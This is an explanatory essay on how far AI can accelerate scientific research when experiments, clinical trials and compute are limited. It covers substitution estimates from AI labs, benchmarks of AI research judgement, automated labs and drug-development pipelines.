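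Amodei limits his estimate of how much AI could speed up research to ten times because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat some of them before they learn what they need. For the same reason, he doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year. Many projects can run at once, but each still has to wait for its own results.

Amodei and Jones disagree less than it appears from their numbers. With θ at −1, Jones's formula allows a tenfold speed-up if the work that AI can't do accounted for less than about 32 percent of the original spending. If that work can't expand, the threshold is 10 percent. So Amodei could accept Jones's model and value of θ and still expect progress to be ten times faster, as long as AI directs nearly everything and laboratories can grow. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" won't make progress ten times faster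 if θ is −1 and people must still do more than half of their present tasks.

Jones keeps the list of tasks fixed, while Amodei expects AI to change it. Amodei thinks experiments will limit AI heavily at first, but that AI will gradually find ways around them, perhaps by developing methods to learn from cells what researchers now learn from live animals. In the formula, that would reduce the share of work that remains. But new tools can also create new work. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who notes that computers transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones.

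### Mathematics and drug development

In September 2025, Jones wrote that a superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is cognition. He thought progress might speed up only modestly in drug development and particle physics, which need many experiments.

Results in mathematics since then fit the first half of this prediction well. In September 2026, Computational Complexity reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had ranked it among the seven most important open problems in their field.

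A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge guided the search from a simpler problem to a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

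The checking took even less time than the discovery. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Confirming that a drug candidate works takes years of trials. Testing an idea in mathematics is also cognition, so AI makes it cheap too, and there is no laboratory owner to pay.

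Drug development has seen no comparable jump. A September 2026 headline on the news site Axios read *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). By October, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus discovered it using both machine learning and physics-based simulations.

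More drug candidates alone may not help. Pearlman discusses an essay by Bruce Booth, a biotech startup investor who believes in AI for biology. Booth expects a "drug abundance" that will worsen the industry's research productivity problems, because more candidates will compete for the same trials.

The contrast between the two fields supports Jones's view that experiments matter, but it is weaker evidence of how much they matter, partly because human trials are slow. The three phases take roughly two to seven years in total, so even a perfect drug that AI designed in early 2026 would probably still be in trials. We would see no approvals yet whether AI eventually makes drug development ten times faster or hardly changes it. Progress could still be much faster after the long wait for the first results, if enough trials can run side by side.

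Mathematics also has an advantage unrelated to the cost of experiments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, so AI may have become better at reasoning about mathematics than about biology. In that case, part of the gap between the fields would close as models improve, even if laboratories stayed the same.

Pass rates for each trial phase will give an earlier indication than approvals. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 percent of drugs normally pass the first phase, 33 percent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass the third, so only 6 or 7 in 100 pass all three. If AI-designed candidates passed the second phase 66 percent of the time and matched other drugs in the first and third, the same number of second-phase trials would lead to twice as many successful drugs.

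## Whether better cognition can replace experiments: evidence from AI research

Nobody has measured how far reasoning can replace experiments in biology, but economists have tried to measure this in AI research. Most experiments there are test runs, in which researchers train or modify a model to see whether a change helps. Each run takes a known number of hours on a known kind of chip, so its cost is easy to calculate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on test runs and only 10 percent on the final training of models it released.

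### How reasoning can save test runs

A good researcher can skip an experiment whose result is predictable, or stop a run that is going badly. Researchers save the most computing power by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for experiments to do one run as large as the one that trained its largest model. If results from runs a thousandth of that size carry over reliably to full scale, it can do 1,000 experiments instead.

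But the benefits of some improvements appear only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better methods reduced the compute needed for initial training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. A researcher who tested such methods only on small models might reject some of the best ones. To find them, even a clever researcher has to run larger tests as models grow.

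### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and human researchers. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from the company database PitchBook, and compute prices came from chip rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements.

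Their method assumes that each developer buys the cheapest mix of people and compute. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, the developer will use more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives the elasticity:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. At that value, when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, developers use about 2.6 percent more of it per employee.

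They then tried a version in which progress depends on how many nearly full-size test runs a developer has the compute to do, rather than on its total compute. They did this by adding to the equation the compute used to train the developer's models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

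In the earlier example with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in cognition with a fixed number of experiments would raise output about 35-fold if the elasticity were 2.58, but not at all if it were zero.

The two versions disagree because they measure the price of an experiment differently. Over these years, a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but models grew so quickly that a full-size run became more expensive. Developers also spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If experiments were getting cheaper, that growing share suggests that developers were replacing people with experiments. If experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that developers had to keep paying for them because people couldn't replace them.

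We can't tell from the data which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct measurements of research compute. They took one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every developer in every year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments by assumption, so we can't learn from the data what developers do when that number changes. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, although the two sources may define training differently.

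The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of one, when Whitfill and Wu used another method. The second estimate never rose above 0.13 in their checks, but all of those checks relied on a fixed ratio or something close to it.

An experiment on the developers themselves would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, reasoning can't replace many test runs.

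### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Much of the interest in this elasticity comes from the possibility that AI progress could keep speeding up without more people or computing power. Better AI does more research, which makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this acceleration sustains itself if each round of improvement leads to a larger one in the next.

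They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past data, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling research effort doubles training efficiency. To keep the process going, the 4.5-point gain must then double research productivity again. They put the threshold at about 15 percent more research productivity per point.

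They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. They say the fourfold figure is also very likely too high, because the engineers were rating themselves. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than earlier ones.

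Experiments affect this calculation through their share of research spending. If a developer minimises its costs, 1 percent more AI reasoning raises its research effort by a percentage equal to reasoning's share of that spending. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more index point is worth 15 to 30 percent more computing power for AI reasoning. To reach the threshold, AI reasoning would have to receive about half of research spending even if the figure is 30 percent, and all of it, leaving nothing for test runs or people, if the figure is 15 percent.

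Nobody outside the developers knows these shares. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of how developers divide their compute between experiments and final training, but not of how much of their total research spending goes to experiments or what kinds of experiments they run. They found no public data on how much is spent on AI reasoning used in research.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Tadepalli finds that both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to humans limit overall progress, as the horn quintet does in Baumol's model. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

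Tadepalli estimated capability using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the longest tasks that models complete in half of their attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. He estimated efficiency from how much less computing power models need to reach the same score.

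Self-sustaining acceleration requires a score above one on both parts. Tadepalli's main estimates are 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency, just above it. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence in 200,000 simulations, both scores exceeded one in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are too poor to estimate a probability.

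The 49 percent figure also isn't evidence about whether reasoning can replace experiments, because Tadepalli's model uses computing power only to run AI researchers, who never have to wait for a test run. Adding a limited supply of experimental compute would make acceleration harder to sustain. But Tadepalli also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions, which would have the opposite effect.

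### TasteVal's test of choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much experimental compute good judgement saves. It gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the study compared the models with the best expert attempt.

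Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, a result that took an expert all 40 hours would take the model about 17. This is good evidence that better reasoning can replace some test runs, at least small ones.

It also suggests that the ceiling in the earlier formula, which assumed a fixed number of experiments, could rise. If reasoning makes each experiment more informative, the effect is the same as adding experiments. The models' efficiency with experimental compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, according to Jaffe and Sherburn.

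The quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts' scores, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no clear sign of speeding up. So models are rapidly getting better at reaching an expert's result with fewer tests, but not at going far beyond it.

The models also haven't invented much. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions by how new their ideas were. Most used known methods or combined them, some modified a known method, and none contained an invented component. About 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts didn't contain any either. The human experts' submissions also contained no inventions, so the problems may be as much the reason as the models. Either way, TasteVal mainly shows that reasoning reduces the number of tests researchers need when they are improving on known methods.

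Predicting results is another way to reduce the number of experiments needed. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The simplest method is to guess that the next score will equal the last one, and random variation between runs limits how accurate any method can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between the simplest method's accuracy and that limit. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030. Even then, the predictions would cover only small experiments of a familiar kind.

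Much of the saving may also depend on clear feedback. Scoring a submission usually took less than ten minutes, and the score was a reliable guide to success. When the scoring method was hidden from the models on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The models also did less than the best experts to rule out chance. Those experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

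TasteVal can't settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, because tests on a single chip can't reveal effects that appear only in full-size runs. Those effects are the main reason to doubt that reasoning can replace experiments.

The results affect the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues counted only the gains from better AI reasoning, but if AI also chooses better experiments, money spent on experiments produces more progress. On TasteVal, efficiency with experimental compute has recently doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the capabilities index, almost exactly the rate that the threshold requires. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if AI directed all experiments and developers spent nothing on human researchers, acceleration would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people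 still received a third of research spending, this would hold only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations because they assume that results on a single chip carry over to the largest developers.

TasteVal also gives the models a question to work on. Choosing a question seems to be harder for them, and it matters because even well-designed experiments waste compute if the question is unimportant. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar pattern in political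 economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Reasoning and testing on the same chips

An AI developer can use a chip to run either an AI researcher or an experiment, so reasoning takes up chips that could have run experiments. This trade-off is now large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100, that would pay for 960 chip-hours, or 40 chips running all day. The real trade-off is smaller because list prices include OpenAI's profit margin and other costs. The heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

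OpenAI's agents are also much better at some research tasks than others. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Checking training runs could save experimental compute if it leads researchers to stop bad runs early, but the success rates don't measure how many test runs AI makes unnecessary.

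Reasoning can be expensive compared with small experiments, as the costs in TasteVal show. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which about $100 went to 40 hours on the chip and around $180 to AI reasoning and coding. That $180 would have paid for another 72 hours of experiments. The human experts cost $9,123 per attempt, mostly because of their salaries.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking would save more compute. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting for results. It used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently as before, although the confidence interval includes zero gain. The total cost rose by 53 percent. Based on their averages, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 and saved about 11 chip-hours, worth less than $30, so running more experiments would have been cheaper. If the same thinking saved the same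 proportion of a larger experiment's compute, it would pay for itself once the experiment needed about five chips instead of one.

How a developer should divide its chips between reasoning and experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Suppose it starts with an even split, and AI then does 100 times as much reasoning per chip. At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer should cut reasoning's share of the chips to 9 percent, and output rises 3.3-fold. At an elasticity of 2, it should raise that share to 99 percent, and output rises about 50-fold.

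OpenAI seems to be moving chips towards reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth doesn't by itself show that reasoning and experiments are substitutes. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. AI was also taking over coding that people used to do, which would increase its share of compute even if it replaced no experiments.

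The elasticity matters less to chip owners than to everyone else in AI research, because chip owners earn money whether a developer buys more reasoning or more test runs. It matters more to human researchers, because AI reasoning competes directly with their work.

### How far this carries over to biology and materials

Anthropic's protein project showed a saving of similar size in early drug discovery. Claude's designs bound their targets about twice as often as those in a typical campaign, so finding one binder took roughly half as many tests. Like TasteVal's problems, each binding test is small and gives a clear answer, but binding tests are slower, since even a fast laboratory takes days to return results.

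Later-stage experiments in biology are more like full-size training runs. AI researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from a series of smaller ones, but biologists have no similarly reliable rule for predicting results in mice from results in a dish, or results in patients from results in mice. Better reasoning could still help researchers choose more promising drugs, but it can't replace a trial in patients until somebody can predict the result. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra cognition adds nothing without more full-size experiments, may therefore be a better guide to clinical trials than TasteVal.

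But the incentive to replace experiments is stronger in biology. Spending an extra $140 on reasoning wasn't worth it to save 11 hours on one chip, but it would be well worth it to avoid a single unnecessary animal study. Drug companies should therefore be willing to buy much more reasoning per experiment than AI developers do, even if each dollar they spend is less likely to avoid an experiment.

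An AI developer that needs more experiments can also move some of its own chips from reasoning to experiments. A drug company that needs more experiments has to hire or build a laboratory, and if laboratories are scarce, their owners can raise their prices. AI research may therefore understate how much the owners of experimental facilities could gain in other fields.

Materials research falls between these cases. Simulations can rule out many candidates before anyone makes them, and a laboratory can test small samples of the rest side by side. But a battery material that works in a small sample may fail when a factory makes it by the tonne, much as a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Durability is even harder to predict from a short test, because some damage appears only after hundreds of charges.

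## How fast the supply of experiments can grow

Where reasoning can't replace experiments, faster research requires more of them. The owners of a scarce kind of experiment earn rent only until others add capacity. Adding capacity may take a few months for standard laboratory tests, but a new drug spends years in clinical trials no matter how many trials run at once. The supply of computing power for AI research is growing much faster than the supply of trials, although local voters have started to oppose the data centres that provide it.

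### Robotic and remote laboratories

A cloud laboratory lets researchers run experiments remotely. They describe the experiment in software, and robots carry it out using samples the researchers send in or materials the lab has in stock. Emerald Cloud Lab and Strateos have sold this service, and Carnegie Mellon University set up the first large academic version, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Small companies can use these labs to run tests without buying the machines.

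OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins with machinery taken from cells rather than with living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's robots prepared them and measured the output, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

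*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the best recipe cost 40 percent less per gram of protein than the previous record and produced 27 percent more protein per litre. R&D World puts the new cost at $422 per gram for a standard test protein, which implies an old cost of about $700.

The work took six months, or about a month per round. With the robots, GPT-5 could try around 6,000 mixtures per round, but it had only six chances to learn from the results. Testing was also the slower step in Anthropic's binder project. In one setup, Claude finished its designs within 48 hours, using up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. At $2.50 an hour, 12,500 hours would cost about $31,000. Twist Bioscience then took almost three weeks to make and test the proteins.

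Even so, a company that wants to run more tests of this kind mostly has to buy more robots. The bigger risk for customers is incompatible equipment. If instructions written for one company's robots don't work on another's, customers can't easily move their experiments, and the first company can charge more even when its rivals have spare capacity. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this "Balkanisation" and describes it as the greatest danger for automated laboratories.

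### Why tests in living systems are harder to expand

Functional tests rely on living cells, tissues or animals. Cells need time to grow before the test and time to respond during it. A laboratory can add incubators, staff and robots, but these don't make cells divide faster. Cells are also inconsistent. The same experiment, with the same cell type and dose, can give a different result in another laboratory, as David Shaywitz writes in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Technicians therefore repeat the whole procedure, often more than once.

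Other work stays manual because robots need fixed steps and can't improvise or handle unusual apparatus as an expert would. Huxiu cites an Eli Lilly pill in the GLP-1 class, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity. Robots can't synthesize it, so people do it by hand.

Running more fast tests doesn't make up for having few slow ones. Huxiu reports that antibody projects usually give standardised results little weight, and that noise builds up as the results accumulate. Jack Scannell, a former drug industry analyst who now runs the biotech company Etheros, describes the opposite approach in an interview (Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*). In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist James Black and his colleagues developed drugs against stomach acid partly by testing them in live animals. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but it showed together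 how much acid the stomach produced, how the body processed the drug and what side effects it had.

### A trial with 153 novices

Slow tests would be easier to expand if AI could guide beginners through them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. Both groups received safety training, but nobody showed them how to do the laboratory work.

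The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. AI helped less with assembling DNA, because the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

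Only nine people finished all three tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. AI has also improved so much since mid-2025 that we can't infer from the trial how well a novice would do with a current model.

This September, the best model scored about 59 percent on a benchmark for optimising laboratory protocols, and most scored in the 40s (Dogum, in *Datapoints Summit 2026 Highlights*), so models' written advice still had room to improve. Better advice would help with choosing materials and fixing mistakes, but beginners would still need hands-on practice.

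### The stages a drug must pass

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to find a molecule, test it in the laboratory and in animals, and then test it in people in three phases. The pass rates in the table cover the years 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | What the company needs to show | Pass rate | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
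| Discovery | A molecule acts on the chosen target | – | Much cheaper design |
| Laboratory and animal tests | It is safe enough to try in people | – | Fewer molecules to make and test |
| Phase I | People tolerate it | 47% | More passes in small samples |
| Phase II | It helps patients | 28% | No clear change |
| Phase III | The benefit holds up in a large trial | 55% | Too few results |
| Approval | The evidence satisfies regulators | 92% | Help with documents |

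Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7 percent chance of reaching the market. The figure was 10.4 percent in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. The drug tracker cited earlier shows a similar overall success rate, but with more of the failures in Phase III.

AI may have raised pass rates in Phase I trials. At small companies, 75 percent of the programmes that used AI passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, well above similar programmes without AI (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). The two groups did about equally well in Phase II. Pearlman cites a 2024 analysis with the same pattern, in which 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I but only about 40 percent passed Phase II. Both samples are small, and the whole industry's Phase I pass rate was already slightly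 above 75 percent between 2006 and 2008, according to Norstella's data.

If Phase II is full, a higher Phase I pass rate saves money but doesn't produce more medicines. To fill 100 places in Phase II, companies need 213 candidates at a Phase I pass rate of 47 percent and 133 at a rate of 75 percent. Either way, about 28 of the 100 go on to Phase III.

The total cost of developing a drug is still rising. *A Drug Has to Answer 5 Questions, AI Made Only One Cheap* (Búza, 2026) cites Deloitte's estimate that 20 large companies spent an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, up from $2.23 billion the year before. The biotech investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expected AI to help with statistics and paperwork in later trials, but not with the hard part, which is negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and recruiting patients.

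### More candidates for the same trials

By a count that Búza cites, the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 22,940 at the start of 2026, or about 5.5 percent a year. Trials aren't keeping up. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, counted 4,364 company-sponsored trials that finished or reached their main goal in 2025, a decrease of 11 percent. This count is only a rough measure of capacity, because it also depends on how many trials companies chose to start years earlier. But trials are also taking longer, partly because of slow recruitment, and the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

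The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 new drugs to reach the market in each of the next five years, compared with an average of 78 over the past five. So it doesn't expect cheap drug design to raise the number of new drugs before the 2030s, although its method relies on past success rates and would miss a sudden improvement.

Bruce Booth, the biotech investor, argued in October that AI will make the crowding worse for three to five years before things improve. As Pearlman summarises his reasoning, AI lets small teams design molecules that once took large departments, but the models were trained on known biology and predict poorly outside it, so most of the new candidates go after targets that are already popular. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets. He expects these programmes to compete for safety testing, manufacturing development and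 trial patients, and many to lose to existing treatments. Patients may still benefit, because the best drug in a crowded field could be very good, but the average investor will earn less.

Other data support the claim about crowding. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is biopharma doing enough to advance novel targets* (2026) reports that 37 targets, about 2 percent of those in active research, account for roughly a quarter of all drugs in development. If 100 programmes against one target each needed 200 patients with the same disease for Phase II, together they would have to recruit 20,000 patients.

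David Pearlman, who comes from drug research, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. He thinks trials would still be the bottleneck even if companies spread their candidates over many new targets. Phase II trials test whether acting on a target helps patients, and a better molecule doesn't make the target more likely to be the right one. In his view, AI can't predict well which targets will help patients because scientists have measured so little of what happens inside the human body.

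Suppose Phase II trials have room for 100 drugs and 30% of them succeed, which is close to the current rate. If AI raises the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 and the new ones are just as good on average, companies that choose among them at random will still get 30 successes. To get 45, they need a test that picks out better candidates.

The test doesn't have to be very accurate. The table assumes that test scores and benefits to patients both follow a bell curve, and that companies take the 100 highest-scoring candidates. A correlation of 0 means the score is useless, and 1 means it is perfect.

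| Correlation between test score and benefit | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 43 |
| 0.23 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 50 |

At current pass rates, 45 Phase II successes would lead to about 23 approved drugs instead of 15, provided Phase III could take 50% more drugs.

If candidates succeed or fail independently, as the example assumes, even a weak test turns extra candidates into extra medicines, and Booth's and Pearlman's conclusion looks too pessimistic. But if hundreds of candidates act on the same target and the target is wrong, they all fail, and choosing the best molecule among them achieves nothing. The crowding that Booth describes therefore matters both because it fills up the trials and because it makes candidates alike.

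AI can already rank its own designs by how well they bind. In the binder project, 49 percent of Claude's first choices bound their targets, compared with 27 percent of all its designs (Anthropic). Nobody has yet shown a similar improvement in how often drugs benefit patients, and the Phase II results so far suggest there hasn't been one.

### Scannell on better tests

In 2012 Scannell and his colleagues pointed out that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. The number has been roughly flat since 2010. Over the same decades, companies became far better at sequencing DNA, working out protein structures and screening large collections of molecules.

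Scannell's explanation is that most of these tools produced more test results without making them more relevant to patients. He calls this relevance predictive validity and measures it by the correlation between a test's results and what later happens in people. In his work, raising that correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening a hundred times more molecules.

This sounds implausible, but a simple calculation supports it. If a company picks the highest-scoring of n candidates, the expected benefit of its choice is:

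ρ × m(n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the benefit, and m(n) is the expected highest score among n candidates. Both the score and the benefit are in standard deviations above the average candidate. The expected highest score rises slowly, from 3.85 with 10,000 candidates to 4.86 with a million. At a correlation of 0.4, screening a million candidates instead of 10,000 raises the expected benefit from 1.54 to 1.94. Keeping the 10,000 candidates and raising the correlation to 0.5 increases it almost as much, to 1.93.

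Adding candidates helps most when there are few, as in the Phase II example. Companies that already screen huge collections gain much less from AI that adds more candidates. Scannell warns that AI trained on results from poor biological models will only produce wrong answers faster.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* article by Scannell, Andreas Bender, Shaywitz and others, also concludes that the later stages of drug development matter most. By Shaywitz's account, it compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at different stages, and found that raising success rates around Phase II had the largest effect. Yet much AI work goes into the earlier stage of finding molecules, where data are plentiful.

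Better tests are scarce partly because their inventors can't keep the gains. Cancer researchers told Scannell that they knew their disease models were poor. But if they paid for a better one and used it to find a good target, competitors would learn the target from the first trial results and make their own drugs against it. Academics have little reason to develop better models either, since checking whether a mouse model matches a human disease is slow and rarely leads to a famous paper. A laboratory could therefore gain very little from developing a test that predicts benefit in patients, even if the test were worth a great deal to the public.

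Scannell has a stake in this argument, because he has advised companies that sell better tests. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that, but it doesn't show how to build a better test. He is optimistic about companies that start from human data and use AI to collect and analyse more of it.

### The case for faster trial rules

Better prediction would make each trial more productive, while changing the rules could let companies run more trials or finish them sooner. The biotech writer Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that regulation and the slow work of running clinical trials will hold back medicine more than ever as AI improves, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research won't change this. She compares the problem to housing, where the technology to build better homes has existed for decades but homes are more expensive than ever because politics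 limits construction.

Some of the delay has nothing to do with biology. No patient benefits from the growing gap between one trial and the next, and standard contracts could save time spent negotiating separately with hundreds of hospitals. Regulators are already trying to speed things up. Roland reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has drafted guidance on how companies can use AI in their applications, and that Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI officer.

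Rule changes that speed up trials can't remove the wait for results. Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off the average time needed to discover a drug, but that algorithms can't get around human safety trials (Fortune (2026)). This wait makes the boldest forecasts hard to meet. In August 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that curing most human disease might be possible in about 5 to 10 years (quoted in Pearlman (2026), *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*). The three phases of trials take so long that most of the cures would have to enter trials almost immediately to be ready in five years.

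Caution also protects people. American rules became much stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Scannell thinks regulators mostly reflect what the public wants, and that few people would go back to the way researchers treated patients in 1950. The best delays to cut are therefore those that don't protect anyone, such as repeated paperwork and slow site approvals.

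Investors disagree about how much depends on trials. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* accepts that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's law, but still expects AI to lead to better medicines as well as more of them. Both could be true, because a drug with a large benefit needs fewer patients to prove it works, so better medicines would also free up places in trials.

### Computing power

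Chips are the fastest-growing of these supplies. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current pace, the computing power sold each quarter would increase about a hundredfold in five years, while the number of drugs in development would rise by less than a third at its average rate since 2001.

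AI researchers don't get all of these chips for test runs, because most other uses of AI require them too. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. It expects that pace to slow.

Fast growth in the supply of chips hasn't ended the shortage. Rental prices rose this year even for older chips, whereas Twist's prices seem to have fallen as its capacity grew. Owners of a scarce input can therefore keep earning economic rent while its production booms, and lose that rent when demand slows.

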